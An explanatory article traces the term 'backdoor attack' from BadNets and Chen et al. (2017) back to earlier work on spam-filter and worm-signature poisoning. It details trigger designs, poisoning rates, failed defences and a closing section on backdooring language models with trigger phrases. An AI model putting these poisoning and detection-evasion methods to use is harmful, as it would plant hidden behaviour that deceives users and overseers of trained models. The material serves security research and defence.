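# BadNets and the origin of the term "backdoor attack" in machine learning security

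## What "backdoor" and "data poisoning" meant before 2017

A backdoor attack on a machine learning model plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Researchers call the feature that activates the behaviour the trigger, and it can be as simple as a sticker. For example, a backdoored model might read road signs correctly but mistake a stop sign with a yellow note on it for a speed limit sign.

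Two 2017 papers made backdoor attacks a standard subject of machine learning security. In *BadNets*, by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University, the attacker trains the model on the victim's behalf. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, the attacker can only add a few examples to someone else's training data. Both papers borrowed older terms, "backdoor" from computer security and "poisoning" from about ten years of work on misleading spam filters and worm detectors.

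The models in both papers are image classifiers. A classifier takes an image and picks one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. It does so by passing the pixel values through layers of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, can number in the millions. Nobody sets these by hand. A training program starts from a set of examples, each an image paired with its label, and adjusts the weights until the network's answers agree with the labels as closely as possible. Gu, Liu and colleagues, in the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, write this as a search for the weights

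Θ* = argmin_Θ Σ L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i)

where F_Θ is the network with weights Θ, x_i is a training image, z_i is its label, and L is a loss function that grows as the network's answer moves away from the label. Whoever controls some of the examples therefore has a hand in the weights.

To check whether training worked, the owner holds back some labelled images, the validation set, and counts how many the trained network gets right. Gu and colleagues' baseline, an ordinary network, scored 99.5% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The test covers only the kind of image the owner thought to collect, so a network can score 99.5% and still do anything at all on other kinds.

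### Backdoors and triggers in ordinary software

In an operating system or an application, a backdoor is code that lets an attacker bypass the normal checks. Chen and colleagues give the usual example of a system that accepts a particular password chosen by the attacker. All other login attempts work as before, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the backdoor, and only someone who knows the password can exploit it. They also cite a real attempt from 2003, when an unknown attacker tampered with a copy of the source code of Linux, the open-source operating system. The change, in a routine called wait, would have given full control of the machine to any program that called the routine with one unusual combination of options that no legitimate program would need.

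Cryptographers also used the term "backdoor attack", at least fourteen years before the two machine learning papers. The first item in Chen and colleagues' list of earlier work on backdoors is a 2003 paper by Adam Young and Moti Yung, "Backdoor attacks on black-box ciphers exploiting low-entropy plaintexts". A black-box cipher is an encryption algorithm whose inner workings the user cannot inspect. The kind Young and Yung describe encrypts the user's messages but also leaks information about the user's key to the designer, who needs only to collect enough of the encrypted messages.

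"Trigger" has a similar history in research on malicious software. In *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (2008), Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues defined a trigger condition as the condition that inputs must satisfy before a program runs its hidden code. Their example is a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, that floods a website with traffic only if the clock reads 10:06 on 9 November. An analyst who runs it at any other minute may see nothing wrong. Their tool, MineSweeper, followed the program's conditional jumps and solved for the inputs that would open each path, usually in under half an hour. A neural network has no such jumps to follow. As Gu and colleagues point out, an attacker who cannot change the network's architecture has to put the condition into the weights. *TriggerScope*, a 2016 paper on Android apps, calls this sort of hidden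 code a "logic bomb" and the search for what sets it off "trigger analysis".

Chen and colleagues cite a paper from this line of work, Kang, Yang and colleagues (2015), *Detecting trigger-based behaviors in botnet malware*, but only for a remark about KeyBoy, malware from 2013 that installs a backdoor and steals information. The citation shows that they knew the literature, but it is weak evidence that they took any vocabulary from it. The overlap in people is stronger evidence, since Dawn Song, one of Chen's four co-authors on the 2017 paper, had also worked on MineSweeper.

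### Poisoning the data a model learns from

A poisoner tampers with the training data, not the software. Spam filters and intrusion detectors were natural targets because they retrain on incoming data, much of which attackers write.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, supplied the terms that most later work used. An attack is *causative* if the attacker influences the training data, and *exploratory* if the attacker leaves training alone and probes the learner for information or weaknesses. An attack violates *integrity* if something harmful passes as normal, and *availability* if it causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes useless and its administrator may switch it off. A *targeted* attacker needs a particular input to get through, such as a chosen exploit, while an *indiscriminate* attacker will accept any. Barreno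 and colleagues treat this last distinction as a matter of degree. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, kept the scheme and added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts secrets from the learner.

Data poisoning is a causative attack in these terms, whatever the poisoner's goal. Chen and colleagues said that "most" earlier poisoning work only lowered a model's overall accuracy. Gu and colleagues said something similar about earlier causative attacks on deep networks, a much smaller group. A common but less careful summary is that early poisoning only lowered overall accuracy, and that backdoors changed this.

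Much of the early work on data poisoning aimed to make a model less accurate. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used optimisation to find training points that would raise the error of a support vector machine, a classifier widely used before deep networks. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. They made the filter useless by controlling only 1% of the training messages. In one version of the attack, which Huang and colleagues describe, the attacker sends emails containing an entire dictionary. Once the filter has trained on these emails as spam, it treats ordinary words as evidence of spam and blocks legitimate mail. The user then turns the filter off, and the spammer's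 advertisements get through.

A narrower variant of this attack targets a single email, such as a customer's order to a business rival. The attacker guesses the email's words and sends spam containing them, so that the filter blocks the email when it arrives. This is still an availability attack, but it might barely increase the number of errors the filter makes across a whole inbox.

### The red herring attack

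A better counterexample dates from the same year as the taxonomy. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, attacked Polygraph, a system that learns to recognise worms. Some worms rewrite most of their bytes with each copy to escape detection, but the few bytes that exploit the flaw in the target's software have to stay the same. To find these, one of Polygraph's learners collects samples of the worm and makes a signature from the byte strings that occur in every sample. A message counts as the worm if it contains all the strings.

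Suppose the attacker adds 400 unnecessary strings to every copy of the worm. Because they occur in every sample, the learner includes them in the signature along with the strings the worm needs. Once the signature is in use, the attacker leaves one unnecessary string out of new copies, which no longer match and so get through. When the defenders catch such a copy, they update the signature to require only the remaining 399, and the attacker drops another. Newsome and colleagues call this the dropped red herring attack. With α unnecessary strings, the signature misses every copy of the worm until the learner has seen α samples, and none after that.

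They estimated the damage with a model of a million vulnerable machines. The defender monitors a thousand addresses and updates the signature everywhere at once, which favors the defender. At first, the worm infects about a thousand machines for each sample the defender catches. Without the attack, the learner needs five samples, and the worm infects 4,990 machines, about 0.5%, before it is stopped. With 400 red herrings, it infects 330,000, or 33%.

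A second version spares the attacker the trouble of watching for updates. Each copy of the worm carries each pointless string with probability p. After s samples, the expected number of pointless strings common to all of them is αp^s, and the signature demands those. A fresh copy contains every one of them with probability p^(αp^s), so the expected miss rate is

F(s) = 1 − p^(αp^s)

With 400 strings and p = 0.995, that comes to about 52% after 200 samples. In the simulation, this version did nearly as well as the first, infecting 305,000 machines with p = 0.999. Newsome and colleagues also tried it on a real exploit against a web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, which they filled with 400 two-byte strings, so the red herrings did not make the worm larger. The measured miss rates agreed with the formula.

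The attack does not make Polygraph worse in general. A signature with more strings is harder to match, so innocent traffic passes at least as freely as before. In the version where the attacker drops the strings, Polygraph would still score perfectly on a validation set of worm samples from the first wave, since they all carry the 400 strings. It fails only when the attacker changes the input in a way that the poisoned training data made effective. Huang and colleagues therefore class the attack as a causative integrity attack.

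That is close to a backdoor but not quite one. The worm gets through because it lacks something, so the attacker has no feature to add to an arbitrary input to get a chosen answer. Each gap also closes as soon as the defenders catch one copy that used it.

In the red herring attack, all the labels are correct, because every sample the learner treats as a worm really is one. Newsome and colleagues used "poisoning" only for planting samples in a training pool, for example by getting harmless traffic into the pool of suspected worms. The red herring attack was therefore not poisoning in their usage, but it is in the current, broader sense of tampering with training data to change what the trained model does.

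The trick fails against Polygraph's other learner, a Bayesian one that adds up evidence from many strings and sets its alarm threshold using innocent traffic. They devised a different attack that does break this learner. The worm's copies carry features that also occur together in a small share of legitimate requests, say 5%. The learner must then either block those requests or miss the worm altogether.

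Huang and colleagues describe another integrity attack, from their earlier research. A detector learns how traffic on a provider's network normally varies and raises an alarm at unusual volumes. The attacker sends extra traffic, or "chaff", along the route they plan to flood later, so the detector learns that large swings on that route are normal. The attacker can increase the chaff gradually. When it grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector's miss rate rose significantly within a few weeks.

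By 2016, targeted poisoning had reached deep networks. *AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) studied collaborative training, in which many users who have no reason to trust one another contribute to a single model. The experiments used MNIST digits and German traffic signs. The paper reports a 99% success rate in getting specific target data misclassified after poisoning only 10% of the training set. Its defence, which looks for malicious users, kept the loss of accuracy to 3% even when 30% of users were hostile.

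A year later, *BadNets* also used digits and traffic signs as test cases, but the attack in *AUROR* has no trigger. It makes the model misclassify ordinary images, so an owner who had held back a fair number of similar images with the right labels would probably have noticed the errors. Barreno and colleagues had proposed a similar check in 2006, in which the owner runs the trained learner on a special test set of known intrusions and their variants and treats an unusually high number of misses as a sign of tampering. This check requires examples of the inputs the attacker cares about, which the owner doesn't have if the trigger is secret.

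## BadNets: experiments in which the attacker trains the model

In 2017, training a large image classifier could take weeks on many processors, so many people paid a cloud company to do it or started from a model that someone else had trained. Gu and colleagues studied what a dishonest supplier could do without being caught. They posted their paper in August 2017 as *BadNets: Identifying Vulnerabilities in the Machine Learning Model Supply Chain*, and presented a four-page version that year at a workshop of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They revised the online text in March 2019. That year, the journal IEEE Access also published a fuller version, with Kang Liu as a fourth author, titled *BadNets: Evaluating Backdooring Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*.

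### The threat model

The user chooses the network's architecture, including the number and size of its layers, and sends it to the trainer along with the training data. The trainer returns the weights. Because the user doesn't fully trust the trainer, they test the network on validation images the trainer never saw, and accept it only if its accuracy reaches a threshold, a\*. The threshold might come from a contract, from what the user knows about the task, or from a simpler model trained in-house.

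The trainer may change anything else. They can add mislabelled images, alter the settings of the training program, or write the weights by hand. Let Θ\* be the weights an honest trainer would have returned and Θadv the attacker's weights. The attacker's first goal is to pass the user's test:

A(F_Θadv, D_valid) ≥ a\*

where A is the network's accuracy on the validation set D_valid. For the second goal, P(x) equals 1 if the image x carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and l(x) is the label the attacker wants for x. For every x with P(x) = 1, the attacker needs

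argmax F_Θadv(x) = l(x) ≠ argmax F_Θ\*(x)

where argmax picks the label with the highest score. In words, every image with the trigger gets the attacker's label, and the honest network would have given a different one. In a targeted attack, the attacker specifies the label. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do.

Taken literally, the second goal allows no failures, a standard that none of the experiments met. It also leaves out images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, where the trigger doesn't need to change the prediction. Researchers now usually exclude those images when they measure an attack. For example, *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) computes the attack success rate only on test images whose true class is not the target label.

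Gu and colleagues put the backdoor in the network's existing weights because the user would notice extra layers. The simplest design would have added a second network, running in parallel, to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the normal output whenever the trigger was present. Without these additions, the same weights had to produce the normal output on clean inputs and the attacker's output on inputs with the trigger. To find such weights, the researchers added poisoned examples to the training data and trained the network as usual.

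### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST and a standard network with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image to pick out local patterns, and two further layers that combine the results. The trigger, placed in the bottom right corner of the image, was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

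BadNets randomly picked a fraction p of the training images and added copies of them with the trigger and the attacker's labels. The originals stayed in the training set with their correct labels, so the same handwriting appeared with and without the trigger, and only the trigger explained the difference in labels.

"BadNets" reports 90 single-target attacks using the single-pixel trigger, one for each way of turning one digit into another. The least successful attack, which turned 1s into 5s, failed on 0.09% of triggered images. On clean images, the 90 networks had error rates between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the network without a backdoor, so a user looking only at validation accuracy would have had little reason to reject any of them.

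In the all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the network output the next digit, so a 3 is classified as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. This is more demanding because the network has to recognize the digit to output the label the attacker wants. The attack failed on 0.56% of triggered images, and the network's error on clean images was 0.48%. Since a network without the backdoor also misclassifies about 0.5% of clean images, most of the failures were probably misread digits rather than missed triggers.

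Gu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share of the training set, using 10%, 33% and 50%. As the share rose, the network made fewer errors on triggered images and more on clean ones, but the attack already worked at 10%. The poisoned images are copies added to the originals, so copying a fraction p of the originals gives a poisoned share of p/(1 + p), and a 50% share means that every training image has a triggered copy. Shares this large are possible for an attacker who controls the whole training process, but not for one who can only slip a few images into someone else's data, as in Chen and colleagues' paper.

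The outsider also has no control over the training program. In some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and the number of images per update to get training to converge. Their threat model allows these changes, but because of them the experiments can't show how much of the attack's success came from the poisoned data alone.

More recent work suggests that an attacker can plant a simple backdoor in a digit classifier by poisoning the data, without controlling the training. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, put a white square of 3×3 pixels in the bottom right corner of MNIST images and relabelled them as 0. They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 training images and trained three classifiers that are much simpler than neural networks. The attack success rate was between 98.6% and 100%, and clean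 accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

One of the three was logistic regression, which scores each digit with a weighted sum of the pixels. If the corner is dark in ordinary images, the weights on its pixels don't affect those images' scores. Training can then make those weights large enough to push any image with the square towards the label 0. This makes the digit test easy for the attacker, at least when every triggered image gets the same label. Adding a fixed amount to one digit's score would not produce the all-to-all attack, in which the target label depends on the digit shown.

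### Traffic signs

The second set of experiments used 8,612 images of American roads, with the position and type of each traffic sign marked. The network was Faster-RCNN, which first finds the regions of an image that might contain a sign and then classifies them. It sorted signs into stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs.

Gu and colleagues tried three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They pasted the triggers onto the training images digitally, scaling them to the size of the sign but not adjusting them for the angle of view. They don't report what share of the training images they poisoned in these experiments. In the single-target version, the poisoned images were stop signs with the trigger, labelled as speed limit signs.

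| Network | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | n/a | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

People usually quote the result for the yellow square. In today's terms, the backdoored network had an attack success rate of 90.3% and a clean accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the honest network. The sticker alone can't explain the attack success rate. When Gu and colleagues tested the honest network on stop signs with the yellow square, it still classified 81.3% of them correctly, so it misclassified at most 18.7% as speed limit signs.

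BadNets states in its introduction that the loss of accuracy on clean images is less than 1%. That is true of the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The averages also hide a larger loss in one class. All three backdoored networks were worse at recognising ordinary speed limit signs, and with the bomb the loss was 12 points. This may be because the attacker had added disguised stop signs to that class. A user who set a minimum accuracy for each class might well have rejected the bomb network.

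Average accuracy can still hide a large loss in a single class. Song and colleagues point out that if one of C equally common classes loses δ points of accuracy, the average falls by only δ/C. In one of their tests, a method for removing backdoors raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points but lowered the accuracy of the worst-hit class by at least 24 points.

For each sticker, Gu and colleagues also trained a network to give a random wrong label whenever the sticker was present. They report results for the yellow square. The backdoored network classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, while the network without a backdoor classified 82.0% of the same images correctly. But the backdoored network's accuracy on clean images was 86.4%, only 3.6 points lower than the other network's, a drop they describe as marginal.

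BadNets also reports an outdoor test. The researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, photographed it, and ran the picture through the backdoored network, which labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a backdoor trained on digitally pasted squares can respond to a real piece of paper. But a single photograph is little evidence of how often the attack would work from a moving car, in poor light or at an angle.

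### How this differs from adversarial stickers

Another group was attacking stop signs with stickers at about the same time, and people often confuse the two attacks. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did not tamper with training at all. They took an honestly trained classifier and computed a pattern that would fool it. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. In its basic form, the search is for the change δ to an image x that solves

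argmin_δ λ‖δ‖ + J(f_θ(x + δ), y\*)

where f_θ is the classifier, y\* is the label the attacker wants, J measures how far the classifier's answer is from y\*, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. The weights θ stay fixed and the attacker looks for the sticker. In a backdoor attack, the attacker fixes the sticker and looks for the weights.

Eykholt and colleagues extended the search to cover many views of the same sign, limited the pattern to patches that look like graffiti, and added a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. Their black and white stickers made a classifier read a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The attack worked in all images from their stationary tests and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. These results are much better evidence of a physical attack than one photograph. However, their classifier received pictures already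 cropped to the sign, while the network in *BadNets* also had to find the sign.

Eykholt and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the finished model, who had to use whatever pattern the search produced. The attacker in *BadNets* needs access to training, but can then choose almost any sticker, including an inconspicuous one. Gu and colleagues compared adversarial examples to bugs in a model that nobody has tampered with. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone found a way to prevent adversarial examples, because part of a neural network's purpose is to recognise particular features and treat them specially.

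In practice, backdoors and adversarial patches can overlap. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes a search for adversarial patches on traffic sign models, some of them backdoored. When a model had a planted trigger for the class of sign under attack, 73% of the patches made the model misclassify the sign as the trigger's target label, so the search had in effect rediscovered the backdoor. Once the researchers removed the patches that overlapped with a trigger, the rest worked about equally well on backdoored and clean models. A backdoor therefore gives the patch search an easy target, but it doesn't seem to make a model easier to fool in general.

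### From American to Swedish signs

In the last experiment, the user does some of the training. They download a backdoored network for American signs and use transfer learning to adapt it to Swedish ones, which fall into five classes. They keep the convolutional layers, which already detect useful shapes, and train the remaining layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

Gu and colleagues had reason to think that the backdoor would survive retraining. In the digit networks, they had found first-layer filters that responded only to the trigger. The traffic sign networks had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. The user keeps this layer, so the network can still detect the sticker. However, the user trains the new layers only on clean images, which don't activate those neurons. The attacker can therefore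 expect the sticker to disrupt the network's answers, but not to make it output a label the attacker has chosen.

The Swedish network built from the backdoored American one scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, a drop of 13.3 points. A Swedish network built from an American one without a backdoor dropped only 2.5 points, from 72.7% to 70.2%, so the backdoor caused most of the first network's drop.

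The abstract of "BadNets", though, reports an average accuracy drop of 25%. To get this drop, the attacker had to strengthen the backdoor before the user downloaded the network, by multiplying the weights leading into the trigger-detecting neurons by a factor k.

| Swedish network | Clean images | Images with the trigger | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 |
| Backdoored, k = 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
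| Backdoored, k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| Backdoored, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| Backdoored, k = 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| Backdoored, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

The headline figure comes from k = 20 and compares two different networks. On images with the trigger, the honest network scored 70.2% and the strengthened one 45.1%, a difference of 25.1 points. Gu and colleagues report a 3% drop in clean accuracy, but their own results show a larger one. The strengthened network scored 68.3% on clean images, which is 4.4 points below the honest network and 6.6 below the backdoored network without strengthening. Whether a user would accept 68.3% depends on a\*, and a user with no honest network for comparison might accept it.

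Strengthening also requires the attacker to edit the weights directly, which nobody can do by contributing training data. The experiment covers only users who keep the convolutional layers fixed. Retraining the whole network might weaken or remove the trigger detector.

### Could an attacker get such a model into circulation?

Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of trained networks. It was a wiki page that listed 39 models when they first described the audit and 44 by the time of the journal version. Most entries linked to a short description on the code-sharing site GitHub. The description gave the address of the weights and was supposed to give a hash, a fingerprint computed from the file. If the hash of the downloaded file doesn't match the one listed, the user knows that the file has changed.

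An attacker could edit the wiki to point to their own model, break into the server that held the weights, or swap the file during download if the connection was unencrypted. Checking the file's hash would not protect users if the attacker edited the wiki, because the attacker could also supply a hash that matched the malicious file. It should expose the other two attacks, but few users seem to have checked. One popular model, Network in Network, had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned this. Gu and colleagues thought that the model's author had probably updated the file and forgotten to update the hash.

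Of the 27 Caffe model descriptions that Gu and colleagues examined for the journal version, 20 had no hash. Caffe's download script checked hashes properly, but it failed to run on 22 of the 27 models. Keras, another popular library, stored a hash for every model, but because of a bug it never compared the hash with the file. When they replaced one hash with zeros, the model still loaded. They reported the bug to the developers.

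BadNets found no backdoored model in either collection, but it did find that a swapped file would probably have gone unnoticed. It recommended that repositories require digital signatures, as software distributors already did. A signature proves who published a model and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't solve the original problem, which is that the publisher may have trained the model dishonestly.

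### The patch attack in recent benchmarks

Researchers still use the attack from *BadNets* as a standard test. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that BadNets was one of the two attacks that defenders tested most often. The modern version usually adds a small square in a fixed corner of the image, which makes the model assign a single target label to images from every class.

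Song and colleagues ran this version on German traffic signs in 2026. They poisoned 10% of the training images, using a white square of 3×3 pixels. The attack success rate was 94.81% and the clean accuracy was 97.51%. These figures are close to the 2017 results, but the task is simpler because the images are already cropped to the sign and the square is always in the same corner, so the network doesn't have to find either.

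The attack is less reliable on harder tasks. Abad and colleagues averaged its success rate over poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, on four architectures with no defence. It succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on MNIST and at least 97% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, it succeeded between 79% and 84% of the time.

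The attack did not always preserve clean accuracy either. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a ResNet-18, one of the most common image networks, fell from 76.9% without the attack to 68.5% with it, a loss that a careful user would notice. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, scored about 91% with or without the attack.

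## Chen et al.: experiments in which the attacker only adds training examples

Chen and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, gave their attacker much less power than the dishonest trainer in *BadNets*. Suppose a company trains its own face recognition system to decide who may enter a building. The attacker works on the team that collects and labels the photographs, or has broken into its files, and can add a few images with false labels. They don't know the network's architecture, haven't seen the rest of the training set, and can't change the training program. They want the system to identify them as someone with more access, such as the chief executive.

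### The definition and the three measures

Chen and colleagues define an attacker by a target label, a key and a function. The target label, y_t, is the person the system should see. The key, k, is their word for the trigger, though it didn't last. The function Σ turns the key into a set of inputs that should all open the backdoor, for instance every photograph of a face wearing a certain pair of glasses. The attacker wants the probability

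Pr(f_θ(x) = y_t), for x in Σ(k)

to be high, where f_θ is the trained network. Their example of "high" is above 90%, whereas the formal goal in *BadNets* allowed no failures. The definition covers any way of installing the backdoor, including editing the weights. They call their own version, in which the attacker adds n examples to a training set of N and n is much smaller than N, a backdoor poisoning attack.

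Chen et al. measured the attack success rate, the clean accuracy, and the attack success rate with a wrong key. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target label a probability above 0.85, as a security system might require. The wrong-key rate is the share of images with a pattern other than the key, such as a different pair of glasses, that the network still assigns to the target label. An attacker wants this rate to be 0%, because a system that identified everyone in sunglasses as the same person would soon arouse suspicion. For this measure they dropped the 0.85 threshold, which makes the test stricter, and still found 0% throughout. They show two examples of wrong keys but don't say how many they tried.

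### A photograph or a pattern as the key

In the simpler strategy, the key is a single photograph, perhaps of the attacker. The attacker makes several copies, adds a random amount between −5 and 5 to every pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 255), and submits the copies under the target person's name.

In the other strategy, the key is a pattern that the attacker can add to anyone's face. One way to add it is to blend the pattern k into the whole image x:

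Π(k, x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x

The blend ratio α sets how visible the pattern is. If a pixel has the value 200 in the pattern and 100 in the photograph, a ratio of 0.2 gives 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. With a ratio of 0.02, the lowest Chen and colleagues tried, the pixel becomes 102, a change nobody would see. They blended in a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise.

An attacker can't blend a cartoon into their own face in front of a camera, so Chen et al. also used glasses as the pattern, replacing only the pixels that the glasses cover. In a third version, they blended faint glasses into the training images, at a ratio of 0.2, and the attacker later wears fully visible ones. A reviewer checking the training images for odd patterns may not notice the faint glasses, but one who compares faces with names could notice that each image shows some other person under the target's name.

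### Results on 1,283 faces

The images came from YouTube videos. After removing people with fewer than 100 images, Chen and colleagues had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They set some aside to make poisoned examples, so the attacker never used the owner's images, and kept ten per person for testing. Most experiments used DeepID, a nine-layer network trained from scratch. Without poisoning, its clean accuracy was 97.83%.

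Adding five noisy copies of one photograph to the training data was enough to plant a backdoor. In each of ten runs, the network gave the target label to the original photograph and to all 20 new noisy copies, while accuracy on clean data stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. But the noise was too slight to change how the photograph looked, so the network may have done little more than memorise one picture. Chen and colleagues didn't test other photographs of the same person, though a door camera would take new ones.

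The pattern attacks are more useful, because one pattern works on many faces, but they needed more examples.

| Pattern | Strength in training | Strength in testing | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.2 | 115 | 83.0% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.2 | 577 | 99.9% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 115 | 53.7% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 115 | 97.4% |
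| Glasses, medium | 1 | 1 | 57 | about 90% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium | 0.2 | 1 | 57 | above 90% |
| Black-framed glasses, large | 0.2 | 1 | 57 | 7.25% |
| Black-framed glasses, medium | 0.2 | 1 | 115 | 22.1% |

The abstract's figure of "around 50" poisoned examples therefore holds only for some patterns. With faint black-framed glasses, the attack almost failed at 57 examples and needed about ten times as many as it did with the purple sunglasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 examples, the attack worked more than 90% of the time for every pair of glasses they tried.

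Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98.0% in the glasses experiments. It fell furthest, to 95.59%, when the attacker added 1,154 examples with the faintest Hello Kitty pattern. This may be because, at a blend ratio of 0.02, the poisoned images are nearly ordinary faces labeled with the wrong names.

A stronger pattern in training isn't always better for the attacker. With 577 training examples of the random pattern, the network responded to a faint version (0.1) in 28.0% of cases when trained on the pattern at 0.1, but in only 6.8% when trained on it at 0.2.

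### Real glasses

For the physical test, the researchers photographed five friends wearing a real pair of reading glasses and a real pair of sunglasses, from five angles with each pair. To test one friend, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, plus up to 180 digitally edited images, so the network was never trained on the face it was tested on.

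The results varied from person to person. With the sunglasses, two volunteers reached 100% after 40 poisoned examples, while the other three stayed below 100% even after 200. With the reading glasses, every volunteer reached at least 20% after 80 examples. Each volunteer had only five photographs, so 20% means that one of them worked. One success may be enough for an intruder who can tilt their head and try again, but 20% is far below the 90% that Chen and colleagues set as a goal.

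Chen and colleagues also found that this attack needed real photographs as well as edited ones in the training set. In *BadNets*, training on images with digitally pasted squares was enough for a real Post-it note to trigger the backdoor, though Gu and colleagues tested this on a single photograph.

### The defences that failed

Chen and colleagues tried three defences. The first was to count the images under each name and look for an unusually large number. This didn't help, because the number of images per name already varied widely in the clean data.

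Chen et al. also computed the average of all the training images and removed the 5% that differed most from it, pixel by pixel. That would discard about 30,000 images, but it removed none of the poisoned ones. They ran this test on the single-photograph attack and the faint-glasses attack, whose poisoned images look much like any other face.

The last defence was to start from a network trained on clean data. They took VGG-Face, a 38-layer network trained on 2.6 million photographs of celebrities, and retrained only its final layer on the poisoned set. This made some attacks harder. The Hello Kitty pattern needed 1,154 examples to reach 92.7%, whereas 230 had given 95.7% on DeepID with the same blend ratios. The faint purple sunglasses also needed 1,154 to pass 90%. But five copies of a photograph still worked every time, and the random pattern became easier to plant, with 11 examples giving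 99.86%.

Detectors have improved since then, mainly by examining the network's internal activations instead of the pixels. *RPP* (2026) compares several on the blending attack, now usually called "Blend". Two early methods of this kind, spectral signatures and activation clustering, found 92% and 96% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about 5% and 6% of the clean ones. At those rates, a defender with 600,000 face images would have to check about 30,000 clean ones to find about fifty poisoned ones. The detectors might also do worse when so few examples are poisoned.

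### How small is the poisoned share?

Fifty-seven examples are about 0.01% of the 600,000 images, while *BadNets* tested no share below 10% on its digits. But most of the 600,000 images show people unrelated to the attack. The average person in the data set has about 470 images, so 57 false ones make up roughly a tenth of the images under the target's name.

The training method makes the share of poisoned examples harder to determine. Chen and colleagues drew 90 images per person for each pass through the data, or 115,470 in all, because some people had many more images than others. They evidently chose the poisoned counts as shares of one pass, not of the whole data set, since the counts of 11, 57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154 are 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of 115,470, rounded down.

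Chen et al. don't say whether the poisoned examples went through the same draw. If they did, and the target was an average person, about 10 of the target's 90 images in each pass would have carried the trigger. If the researchers instead added all 57 to every pass, the trigger would have appeared in 57 of the target's 147 images, or 39%, and the network would have trained on each poisoned image about five times as often as on an ordinary one. The round fractions are some evidence for the second arrangement, but not proof.

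The figure "0.01% of the data" describes how much the attacker has to add, but it may understate how much of the training went to the backdoor. Because the clean training set was always the same size, these experiments can't show whether an attacker needs a certain number of examples or a certain share of the training data, which would require varying both.

### Count against share in language models

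The largest test of this kind used language models, which learn to continue text. They have no fixed list of labels, so the attacker wants a type of behaviour instead of a target label, and the trigger is a phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

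The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference, yet they had about the same effect on both.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training a partly trained model so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also checked that a similar but incorrect trigger left the model's behaviour unchanged. This is the same as Chen and colleagues' wrong-key test, but with a different name.

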